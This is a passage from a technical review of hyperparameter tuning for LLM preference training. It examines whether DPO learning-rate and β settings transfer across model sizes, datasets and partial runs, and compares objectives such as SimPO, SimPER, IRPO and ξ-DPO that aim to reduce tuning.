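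The realigned model can still be useful in that case, since $\lambda = 2$ may give better responses regardless of which $\beta$ it corresponds to. But this doesn't show how to train a model that behaves the same way. More steps, a higher learning rate or a lower $\beta$ could each move the model further, though not necessarily in the same direction.

None of these previews can compare learning rates. Reweighting and best-of-n describe an optimum that doesn't depend on the learning rate, and DeRa's results reflect the one learning rate used to train its model. Manujith and colleagues trained all their SDXL models at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-8}$, so their comparison with trained models covers only that rate. If the best $\beta$ depends on the learning rate, as it can in a short run, a sweep over $\lambda$ finds the best regularisation strength only for the learning rate used in training.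 Repeating the sweep for four learning rates would take four training runs, compared with 16 for a 4×4 grid.

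## Do settings found on a smaller model, other data or a shortened run carry over?

Comparing learning rates takes some training, but a practitioner can reduce it by tuning a smaller model from the same family, copying settings that worked on another dataset, or training each candidate for only part of a run. Ranking by reward score has to improve on these shortcuts. If the first third of a run ranks the candidates well, a score taken before training has to be nearly as accurate, or save so much compute that a few mistakes don't matter.

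### A smaller model from the same family

Mahadik and colleagues trained all five Qwen3 sizes under the same nine configurations, so the rankings of those configurations can be compared directly across sizes. The table gives the rank correlations between sizes.

| Sizes compared | Average of four chat benchmarks | Average of all eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B with 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 4B, 8B and 14B with one another | 0.48 to 0.82 | −0.02 to 0.67 |
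| Either small model with any of the three larger ones | −0.72 to −0.13 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

On chat, the models fall into two groups, with rankings that agree within each group but disagree between them. On all eleven benchmarks, the rankings of the two small models agree even better, but those in the other group no longer all agree. The 4B ranking still resembles the 8B one (0.67) but has little in common with the 14B one (0.23), and the rankings of the two largest models are practically unrelated (−0.02).

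With nine candidates, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so most of these figures are weak evidence on their own. The six comparisons between a small and a large model are more convincing together, because all of them give negative correlations on both measures. But they involve only five models, so they aren't independent.

Much of the reversal probably arises because the best learning rate changes with model size. In each model's full grid, the learning rate with the best chat score was $8\times10^{-6}$ at 0.6B, $4\times10^{-6}$ at 1.7B, and $4\times10^{-7}$ at the three larger sizes. The nine shared configurations cover only $1\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$. Within that range, higher rates tend to score better on the small models, whose best rates are at or above the top of it, and lower rates tend to score better on the large models, whose best rate is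 below it. The rankings can therefore reverse even if every model responds to the learning rate in the same way around its own best value.

If the best learning rate changed predictably with model size, small models could still help choose it for larger ones, but Mahadik and colleagues warn against using the trend in their results to predict the best rate for another size. They estimated each model's best rate by fitting a smooth surface to its chat scores. The estimates generally fall as model size increases, but they rise from 0.6B to 1.7B. The 0.6B estimate is also doubtful because the two judges disagreed about that model.

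The regrets measure what a practitioner would have lost by copying a setting. Of the nine configurations, the one with the best average across all eleven benchmarks at both 0.6B and 1.7B had a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.01. It was almost the worst of the nine on the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret was only 0.287 on the 8B model, which is further away in size. Copying from a larger model doesn't guarantee a good result either, though it worked in one case, where the 8B model's best configuration had a regret of 0.028 at 4B.

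The paper's figures for 14B are not quite consistent. It lists the same best shared configuration for 8B and 14B, so both should have the same regret at 4B, but it reports 0.028 for one and 0.251 for the other. The two analyses may have standardised the benchmark scores over different sets of configurations, which can change which configuration ranks first when the top two have similar scores.

Settings also don't carry over reliably between similarly sized models from different families. Over the same nine configurations, the rank correlation was 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, but −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

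### Why the rules from pretraining don't apply

In pretraining, hyperparameters tuned on a small model can work well on a larger one. The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) scales a network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the network gets wider. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends this approach beyond width. A learning rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model carried a small penalty on a 483-million-parameter one, and a rate tuned on a model with 136 million parameters or more carried virtually none.

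Even there, the learning rate didn't transfer to longer runs that added updates at a fixed batch size. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the best rate for large models and datasets is higher than a straight line through smaller runs on a log-log plot predicts.

Preference training starts from a finished model, so μP does not apply. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, point out that a pretrained model's width is fixed and that μP's scaling rules assume a particular random initialisation. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, is a separate model with its own weights and its own supervised fine-tuning, not a narrower copy of Qwen3 14B.

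Their alternative, TipSweep, keeps the target model and trains less of it. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. TipSweep freezes all but the last block, tries several learning rates on that block, and converts the best one, $\eta_1$, into a rate for all $L$ blocks:

$$\eta_L \approx \begin{cases}\eta_1/L & \text{if 32-bit weights accumulate the updates,}\\ \eta_1/\sqrt{L} & \text{if the updates go straight into 16-bit (BF16) weights.}\end{cases}$$

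The first rule follows if every block contributes about equally to lowering the loss. Updating $L$ blocks then lowers the loss about $L$ times as much as updating one, so the learning rate has to be $L$ times smaller to keep the total reduction the same.

The second rule comes from rounding. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than half that gap is rounded away. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller and also causes more of them to be rounded away. The loss reduction is then proportional to $L\eta^2$ instead of $L\eta$, and the rate needs to fall only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a model with 32 blocks, the two rules give rates that differ by a factor of 5.7.

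The rules held approximately across SFT and DPO runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Because the frozen blocks' outputs can be stored and reused, searching 16 learning rates for Llama 2 7B and then doing the final full run takes about an eighth of the compute of 16 full runs. On a 6.7B model, a search over five rates took about half the GPU-hours of one full run.

TipSweep, though, defines the best learning rate as the one with the lowest training loss. Mahadik and colleagues found that low validation loss was a poor guide to DPO quality, and training loss may be no better. TipSweep also can't choose $\beta$, because $\beta$ changes the loss directly. At a given $\beta$, it could find a reasonable centre for a learning-rate search, but someone would need to test the resulting models on chat benchmarks.

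### Other preference data

Copying settings from a published recipe usually changes the data as well as the model. To separate the two effects, Mahadik and colleagues kept each Qwen3 model's SFT starting point but reran the nine shared configurations on UltraFeedback instead of Dolci-Instruct, their main preference dataset. The table shows the configuration (learning rate and $\beta$) with the best average across all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using it on the other dataset.

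| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

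At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine configurations on each dataset was the worst on the other, so picking a configuration at random would have worked better on average than copying the best one from the other dataset.

Every Dolci winner has the lowest $\beta$ in the grid, and every UltraFeedback winner has the highest learning rate. The true optima may therefore lie outside the grid, and the regrets don't show how far apart those optima are. Two datasets are also too few to show how common such a reversal is.

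UltraFeedback is also smaller than Dolci, so one pass took 469 updates instead of 2,031. A shorter run may need a higher learning rate to move the model as far, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After 600 updates on Dolci, more than a full UltraFeedback run, the 8B ranking already had a correlation of 0.76 with the final Dolci ranking. One could check this more closely by using the published checkpoint scores to compare the Dolci rankings at step 400 with the final UltraFeedback rankings.

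Retuning one of the two settings is sometimes enough. On Dolci, with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$, lowering $\beta$ from the 0.04 copied from UltraFeedback to 0.01 reduced regret at 8B from 1.00 to 0.287. At 4B, the same change made no useful difference (regrets of 0.92 and 0.997).

### The first part of the run

A partial run uses the right model and the right data, and leaves out only the later updates. Mahadik and colleagues saved and scored checkpoints throughout training, so they could compare early rankings with final ones without training anything new. At about 30% of training, the rank correlations were:

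| Qwen3 size | Dolci, all eleven benchmarks, step 600 | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks, step 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

All ten correlations are positive, unlike those between model sizes. They are lowest for the 14B model, where a search takes the most compute and a good proxy would save the most compute.

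The clearest comparison is on the 4B model, where picking the configuration with the best score at step 600 gave zero regret and copying the best configuration from the 1.7B model gave nearly the maximum regret. Tuning on the smaller model didn't save compute either. At the average compute per run, training the nine shared configurations fully on the 1.7B model takes about 280 GPU-hours, while training them to step 600 on the 4B model takes about 265.

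No single stopping point was reliable. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B chat ranking at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, though this recovered to 0.72 by step 144. With the Llama models, choosing at step 400 (20% of the run) found the eventual best configuration at 3B and 8B, but had a regret of 0.145 at 1B. The 1B model's best configuration didn't rank first until step 1,400, and it dropped out of first place at the last checkpoint before the end.

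It is therefore safer to use partial runs to make a shortlist. Suppose a group trains 16 configurations to step 600 and finishes only the best four. This takes about 7.5 full runs' worth of training instead of 16, or roughly 750 GPU-hours instead of 1,590 for the 4B model. The group does slightly more evaluation, because it scores 16 checkpoints and then four finished models.

These partial runs followed the learning-rate schedule of a full-length run, so they could have been continued, and their learning rate was still at 78% of its peak at step 600. In a run planned to end at step 600, the rate would fall to zero by then. The candidates might rank differently under that schedule, and the run would be harder to continue.

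The early and final scores also come from the same run, so a lucky seed may raise both. The correlations therefore probably overstate how well a partial run predicts a fresh run with another seed, though this doesn't matter for a group that will keep the finished model.

Mahadik and colleagues varied only the learning rate and $\beta$, so their results don't show whether partial runs would rank data-generation settings equally well. Testing the 36 combinations of steering strengths in ICON² with runs stopped at 30% of training would take around 85 GPU-hours, compared with less than one for reward scores. If partial runs do rank these settings well, a group could score all the combinations first and then do partial runs only for the few whose scores are close.

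### Small models and short runs together

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents joint fidelity hyperparameter optimisation (JF-HPO), which uses both shortcuts at once. The method was developed for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answer, so this is not preference training, although the objective includes a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

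The search covers six hyperparameters: the learning rate and its schedule, the KL coefficient, the number of answers per prompt, and two limits on the size of an update. It repeats these steps until the time runs out:

1. A Gaussian process, fitted to the results so far, predicts how each configuration would score after a given number of training steps. JF-HPO picks the configuration and run length with the highest expected improvement per unit of time.
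2. A small model from the same family as the target, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, trains under that configuration. If an earlier, shorter run of the same configuration exists, training resumes from its checkpoint.
3. The run stops early if the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step for five steps in a row, if the training reward falls by more than 10% per step for five steps, or if the reward stays at zero that long.
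4. The resulting score goes back into the Gaussian process.

The target model then trains for three epochs with the best configuration. The researchers compared JF-HPO with random search, BOHB and the settings recommended for VeRL, their training software. Each search had 48 hours. The table gives the mean accuracy over four benchmarks and the time per trial on one of them, GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Hours per trial, Llama | Hours per trial, Qwen |
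|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 58.63 | 75.92 | | |
| Random search | 64.80 | 77.58 | 5.38 | 8.80 |
| BOHB | 71.79 | 78.13 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| JF-HPO | 72.97 | 79.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

At the Qwen rates, 48 hours allows about 5 trials of random search, 22 of BOHB and 81 of JF-HPO. The Llama comparison understates the saving, because the other two methods used four GPUs throughout, while JF-HPO used two until its last trial.

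The paper reports that JF-HPO improves on the recommended settings by 5.8% to 111.6%. The largest relative gain was for Llama on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 22.99% to 48.64%. BOHB reached 48.62% on the same test without a small model, so nearly all of that gain came from searching for settings rather than from the small model. For Qwen on MATH, BOHB scored higher than JF-HPO (70.29% against 68.19%).

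In an ablation on GSM8K, the full method scored 88.17%, and the version without the small model scored 86.88%. With 1,319 test problems, that gap is about one standard error if the two scores are independent. Removing checkpoint reuse lowered the score more, to 84.84%.

### Why small models may work there

There is little direct evidence that the small model ranks configurations well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B under five random configurations and found a rank correlation of 0.90. With only five configurations, this means the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in 24. They also found that learning rates above $5\times10^{-6}$ could look promising on the small model but cause the large one to overfit. Mahadik and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in DPO.

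A wider search range could explain much of the difference. JF-HPO's learning rates run from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$, a factor of 200, while the shared DPO configurations span a factor of four. Suppose that a model's score falls with the squared distance from its best learning rate on a logarithmic scale, and that the best rate is $3\times10^{-6}$ for the small model and $1.2\times10^{-6}$ for the large one. The same two models then give very different results depending on the candidates:

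| Candidate learning rates (× 10⁻⁶) | Rank correlation | Regret of the small model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.0625, 0.25, 1, 4, 16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In both cases, $4\times10^{-6}$ works best on the small model and $1\times10^{-6}$ works best on the large one. The wide range only adds values that do worse on both models. So a small model can help find the right region but be useless for the final choice within it, which would then need partial runs on the target model.

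Whether settings carry over may also depend on how quality is measured. School mathematics problems have definite right answers, although a small model's accuracy on them is noisy, whereas the chat ranking at 0.6B changed with the judge. Chen, Xiao and colleagues say they didn't test open-ended writing, where the best hyperparameters may be different.

A slightly biased ranking of 81 configurations may also lead to a better choice than an accurate ranking of five. The KL coefficient transferred better than the learning rate, but it had little effect on the result.

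It isn't clear how much the search uses the target model. In the description of the experiments, the target model is run at the longest training length, which would let the search correct the small model's mistakes. But the published algorithm trains only the small model, and according to a note on GPU use, the target model is used only for the last trial. If the settings were chosen with the small model alone, the results are stronger evidence for using a small model.

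### Learning from past runs

*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (Chwa, Wu and Lu, 2026) presents AutoPipe, which configures SFT followed by GRPO on medical questions. AutoPipe starts from a record of earlier experiments and searches a space of 34,992 configurations, covering six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Before the search, AutoPipe trains a ranker on 600 configurations from earlier runs. The ranker is a set of decision trees that takes the hyperparameters and features of the dataset, such as its length and vocabulary. It learns to predict which configuration did better by comparing pairs of runs on the same dataset. It can then score every configuration for a new dataset without any training. Across ten datasets, each held out in turn, its scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.675 with the true results.

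The search then corrects the ranker. For each of 15 trials, AutoPipe runs only the first half of SFT and no reinforcement learning. A second model uses the training curves to predict how far the final result will depart from the ranker's score, and a Gaussian process spreads those corrections to similar configurations. The next trial is the configuration $c$ with the highest value of

$$w\,s(c) + b + \mu(c) + \kappa\,u(c),$$

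where $s(c)$ is the ranker's score, $b$ is a correction for the whole dataset, $\mu(c)$ is the predicted correction for this configuration and $u(c)$ is its uncertainty. The weight $w$ falls from 1.0 to 0.7, so the ranker's influence shrinks as evidence builds up, while $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours untested regions. At the end, AutoPipe trains the chosen configuration in full.

| Method | How it scores trials | Mean accuracy | H200 GPU-hours |
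|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best configuration from other datasets | No trials | 0.529 | 4.1 |
| Ranker alone | No trials | 0.557 | 6.4 |
| Random search | Partial runs | 0.510 | 6.2 |
| AutoPipe | Partial runs | 0.594 | 9.5 |
| Random search | Full runs | 0.573 | 61.7 |
| BOHB | Partial and full runs | 0.593 | 98.5 |
| RGPE | Full runs | 0.599 | 75.6 |

RGPE, the most accurate method, also learns from earlier tasks. It combines models fitted to those tasks with one fitted to the new dataset. AutoPipe came within 0.005 of RGPE's accuracy with about an eighth of the compute, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When AutoPipe relied on partial runs alone, without the ranker, its accuracy fell to 0.511. Stopping SFT at 25% instead of 50% lowered accuracy to 0.561, and continuing to 75% didn't help.

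The first row shows another test of copying settings between datasets. Its average combines very different scores, from 0.659 on one dataset, the best result of any method there, to 0.018 on another. Guessing would score far above 0.018 on these benchmarks, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Chwa and colleagues also tested a dataset whose questions came from a source absent from the earlier runs. The copied configuration scored 0.181 on it, compared with 0.624 for AutoPipe.

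The GPU-hours don't include the 600 earlier runs. At about 4 GPU-hours each, the average for a full trial of random search, those runs would have taken roughly 2,500 GPU-hours. AutoPipe saves about 56 GPU-hours per dataset compared with TPE, which reached 0.588 using full runs, so a group without logs would have to tune about 45 datasets to save as much compute as the earlier runs used. A group that already has the logs doesn't need to do those runs.

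Comparing runs across different base models may make the ranking look easier than it would be for most practitioners. A ranker can get many pairs right just by learning that an 8B model usually beats a 1B one, which doesn't help someone who has already picked a model. The paper doesn't report the correlation within a single base model.

AutoPipe's partial runs also end before reinforcement learning begins. Two configurations with the same SFT settings but different learning rates for reinforcement learning therefore produce the same training curves, apart from random variation, and AutoPipe can distinguish them only by using results from earlier experiments. The same would be true of the learning rate and $\beta$ in DPO. Comparing those settings on a new dataset would require continuing the partial run into preference training, as Mahadik and colleagues did.

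## Can the training objective be changed so that less needs tuning?

Small models and partial runs reduce the compute needed for each comparison. A search also takes less compute if there are fewer settings to compare, and some researchers have redesigned the training objective to reduce that number. However, many methods related to DPO have added settings.

### Why SimPO has two settings

If $a$ is a response's average log-probability per token, SimPO's loss on a pair is

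$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - m\big),$$

where $m$ is the target margin. (The papers write it as γ, but it has nothing to do with steering strength.)

SimPO has no reference model and uses a margin in its place. In DPO, the model has to favour the chosen response by more than the reference model did, so each pair has its own threshold. As Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ξ-DPO*, SimPO in effect replaces those thresholds with a single margin for all pairs, which someone has to choose.

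The settings $\beta$ and $m$ can't be tuned separately. The expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero when $a_w - a_l = m/\beta$, so changing $\beta$ also changes the target gap between $a_w$ and $a_l$. With $m = 1$, the target gap is 0.5 when $\beta$ is 2 and 0.1 when $\beta$ is 10.

Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8B model with SimPO on pairs with small reward gaps and on pairs with large ones, and had GPT-4 judge the results:

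| Data | β | Win rate, m = 6 | m = 3 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

They conclude that the margin matters much more when the gaps are small. But $\beta$ also differs between the rows, so $m/\beta$ runs from 3 down to 0.5 in the first row and from 0.6 down to 0.1 in the second. A ratio of 3 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as probable, on average, as the rejected one's. That target may be too high for any data, so the collapse to 3.2% may have little to do with the type of data.

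### An objective with no coefficients

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove both settings. Their objective uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which equals $\exp(-a)$. Its inverse, $p = \exp(a)$, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp(a_w) + \exp(a_l) = p_l - p_w.$$

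This objective has no $\beta$, no target margin and no reference model. SimPO pushes $a_w$ up and $a_l$ down with equal force, while SimPER weights the two pushes by $p_w$ and $p_l$. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.1, the upward push is five times as strong, and the downward push weakens as the rejected response becomes less probable. In Xiao and colleagues' training curves, chosen responses lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO. A falling probability of chosen responses was the warning sign Tang found in the tool-calling agent's logs.

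Some choices remain, but they are built into the formula. One could raise both probabilities to a power $k$ and tune it, but SimPER fixes $k$ at 1. Averaging over tokens is another fixed choice. Without it, a Mistral 7B model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 15.8 to 1.7.

The loss also doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point, since it keeps falling as $p_w$ approaches 1 and $p_l$ approaches 0. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore take over part of $\beta$'s role in DPO.

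### A gain that did not reappear

Xiao and colleagues compared SimPER with six other objectives on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. SimPER had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases. Its largest lead over SimPO, the next-best method, was 5.7 points, on Mistral 7B Instruct. SimPER also had the best average rank over ten static benchmarks for every starting model. With Llama 3 Base, it scored 51.0 on GSM8K, compared with 31.5 for SimPO.

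*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested SimPER as a baseline, searching the same four learning rates. The table shows length-controlled win rates from both papers.

| Starting model | DPO, original | SimPO, original | SimPER, original | DPO, retest | SimPO, retest | SimPER, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
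| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 25.2 | | | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer data | | | | 46.6 | 50.7 | 41.8 |

In the retest, SimPER did worse than both DPO and SimPO every time. On Mistral 7B Instruct, its score was 13.3 points lower than in the original paper, while SimPO's differed by 0.7 points.

Differences in evaluation can explain some of this, but not most. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 26.0 before any preference training in one paper and 22.9 in the other, so about 3 points can come from the evaluation alone. The two groups also used different training code. Someone would have to run both versions side by side to find the cause, and until then the 5.7-point gain is doubtful.

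Xiao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. But *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the same AlpacaEval 2 baseline scores, to the decimal, for the two instruction-tuned models, and says they were taken directly from SimPO's official report. Xiao and colleagues' baseline scores for these models probably came from that report too, rather than from new runs. If so, their comparison mixes two evaluations.

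### Learning the margin

Jang and colleagues' own method, IRPO, keeps $\beta$ but learns a separate margin for each pair. It starts from the RLHF objective and replaces the reference model, which training normally stays close to, with $\pi_w$, the unknown distribution that the chosen responses came from. It also lowers the reward of text that is probable under $\pi_l$, the distribution that the rejected responses came from.

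Nobody has access to $\pi_w$ or $\pi_l$, but the loss needs only their ratio. IRPO estimates it by training a second model, the discriminator, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. If $d(y)$ is the probability it gives to "chosen", then $\pi_w/\pi_l = d/(1-d)$, and the margin for a pair is

$$m(y_w,y_l) = \beta\log\!\left(\frac{d(y_w)}{1-d(y_w)}\cdot\frac{1-d(y_l)}{d(y_l)}\right).$$

If the discriminator gives the chosen response 80% and the rejected one 30%, the product in brackets is 4 × 2.33, or 9.3. The expression inside $\sigma$ then reaches zero when the model makes the chosen response 9.3 times as probable as the rejected one. Changing $\beta$ doesn't move that target, because $\beta$ multiplies both the margin and the model's log-probabilities, and this removes the coupling that makes SimPO hard to tune.

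The margin is only as good as the discriminator. If a superficial cue lets the discriminator separate the responses with 99% confidence on both sides, the target ratio becomes 9,801. Pairs like those Chen and colleagues made with opposing system prompts could therefore get very large margins.

Jang and colleagues tested IRPO with and without averaging over tokens. The averaged version beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases, by 2.3 to 5.7 points of length-controlled win rate, but it lost to SimPO in three. On Arena-Hard's style-controlled score, it beat DPO only on Mistral 7B Base. Without averaging, the Mistral 7B Instruct model wrote responses about twice as long as DPO's. Users of IRPO therefore have to decide whether to average, and they also have to choose settings for the discriminator, such as its size and learning rate. The researchers gave it the same learning rate as the main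 model and didn't search for a better one.

### Reading the margin off the data

ξ-DPO replaces SimPO's two settings with a single number, ξ, calculated before training. It measures the separation of a pair as a ratio:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{pair}} = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}.$$

If $a_w = -0.8$ and $a_l = -1.2$, the ratio is 0.2. Multiplying both values by $\beta$ doesn't change the ratio, so $\beta$ drops out. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - \rho_{\mathrm{pair}})$, where LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. Training therefore depends mostly on pairs whose ratio is below ξ, and pairs above ξ have almost no effect. Without LeakyReLU, the loss pulled well-separated pairs back together, and one model's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training.

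Setting ξ takes no training and one pass over the data, in which the starting model computes the ratio for every pair. Fan and colleagues then set ξ to the 95th percentile of these ratios if a strong reward model such as ArmoRM labelled the pairs, and to the 99.9th percentile if a weaker one did. This gave values from 0.28 to 0.9 on their four datasets. The procedure is a proxy, as is scoring steering strengths with a reward model.

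They checked the rule by training at neighbouring percentiles:

| Data | Percentile | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reward model | 90 / 92 / 95 | 56.4 / 57.2 / 57.5 |
| Weaker reward model | 97 / 98 / 99.9 | 32.4 / 32.9 / 33.2 |

The choice makes little difference within these ranges, but in both rows the best value is the highest one tested, and for the data with strong labels it could go higher. The tests also don't measure how much harm it does to put a dataset in the wrong category, which is a real risk for someone using a reward model of middling quality.

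ξ-DPO beat the reported SimPO results by 1.9 to 3.3 points on four starting models. It also beat α-DPO, a relative of SimPO with a margin that varies between pairs, on three of them. Most of these gains are no larger than the 3-point difference between two papers' scores for the same untrained model.

### Adjusting β during training

A fourth approach keeps DPO's loss and lets $\beta$ change as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues do this separately for each pair in a method called ε-DPO. They ask whether a slightly different $\beta$ would separate the two responses better, and they estimate the answer with the same logit mixing that Liu and colleagues use in DeRa. At each update:

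1. The current model and the reference model process the pair, as they do in ordinary DPO.
2. Mixing their logits with $\lambda = 1+\varepsilon$ imitates a model trained at $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, and $\lambda = 1-\varepsilon$ imitates one trained at $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$.
3. If the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses grows steadily as $\beta$ falls, the pair uses the lower value. If it grows steadily as $\beta$ rises, the pair uses the higher one. Otherwise $\beta$ stays the same.
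4. The average over the batch becomes the starting $\beta$ for the next update.

The estimate needs no further passes through either model. If the mixing were exact for whole responses, the gap would change by $\varepsilon\Delta$, so the test would only check whether the DPO margin $\Delta$ is positive. Mixing token by token complicates the test, but pairs that get a higher $\beta$ still have smaller margins on average.

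The method still needs a starting $\beta$, and it adds ε. Small values of ε can have large effects because the changes to $\beta$ accumulate. Suppose $\beta$ starts at 0.1, ε is 0.01, and in every batch the method selects the lower value for 60% of pairs, the higher one for 30% and neither for 10%. After the 469 updates of one pass through UltraFeedback, $\beta$ would be about 0.025. With an ε of 0.02, it would be about 0.007.

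The estimate, like DeRa's, is reliable only near the optimum, and the model is furthest from the optimum early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why a larger ε tended to lower performance at the start in their experiments.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts $\beta$ for whole batches. β-DPO raises $\beta$ when margins are large, while ε-DPO tends to raise it when they are small. Because these opposite rules both beat a fixed $\beta$, the gains are weak evidence for either rule. A useful control would be plain DPO with a $\beta$ that follows the average path from an ε-DPO run. If it did equally well, adjusting $\beta$ for individual pairs would be unnecessary.

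### What "without hyperparameters" leaves to tune

SimPER's title claims that the method has no hyperparameters, but this is true only of the loss. Xiao and colleagues state in their appendix that it needs no additional hyperparameters "beyond the learning rate", and they try four learning rates for every method in their search. The ranges they list amount to 4 runs for SimPER, 12 for DPO and 48 for SimPO. ξ-DPO and ε-DPO don't set the learning rate either, and the main texts of their papers don't explain how it was chosen.

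Jang and colleagues also searched four learning rates, but their estimate of tuning time doesn't include that search. The last column below adds it. All times are for 16 A100 GPUs.

| Method | Combinations of loss settings | Hours per run | Reported tuning hours | Hours with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2.0 | 6 | 24 |
| SimPO | 18 | 1.5 | 27 | 108 |
| α-DPO | 24 | 2.0 | 48 | 192 |
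| IRPO | 3 | 3.7 | 11 | 44 |

If a SimPER run takes as long as a SimPO run, SimPER's four runs would take 6 hours. IRPO takes less than half of SimPO's total time, but it takes nearly twice DPO's because it also has to train the discriminator.

The tuning budgets in both papers were therefore unequal. Jang and colleagues say they tuned the baselines without trying to equalize the budgets. SimPO's wins in their tests came from up to 72 runs, compared with 4 for SimPER and 12 for each version of IRPO. The best-tuned scores don't show which method would do best for someone limited to four runs.

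These searches covered only learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$, on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best learning rate for chat with Mahadik and colleagues' smallest model was $8\times10^{-6}$, eight times the top of that range.
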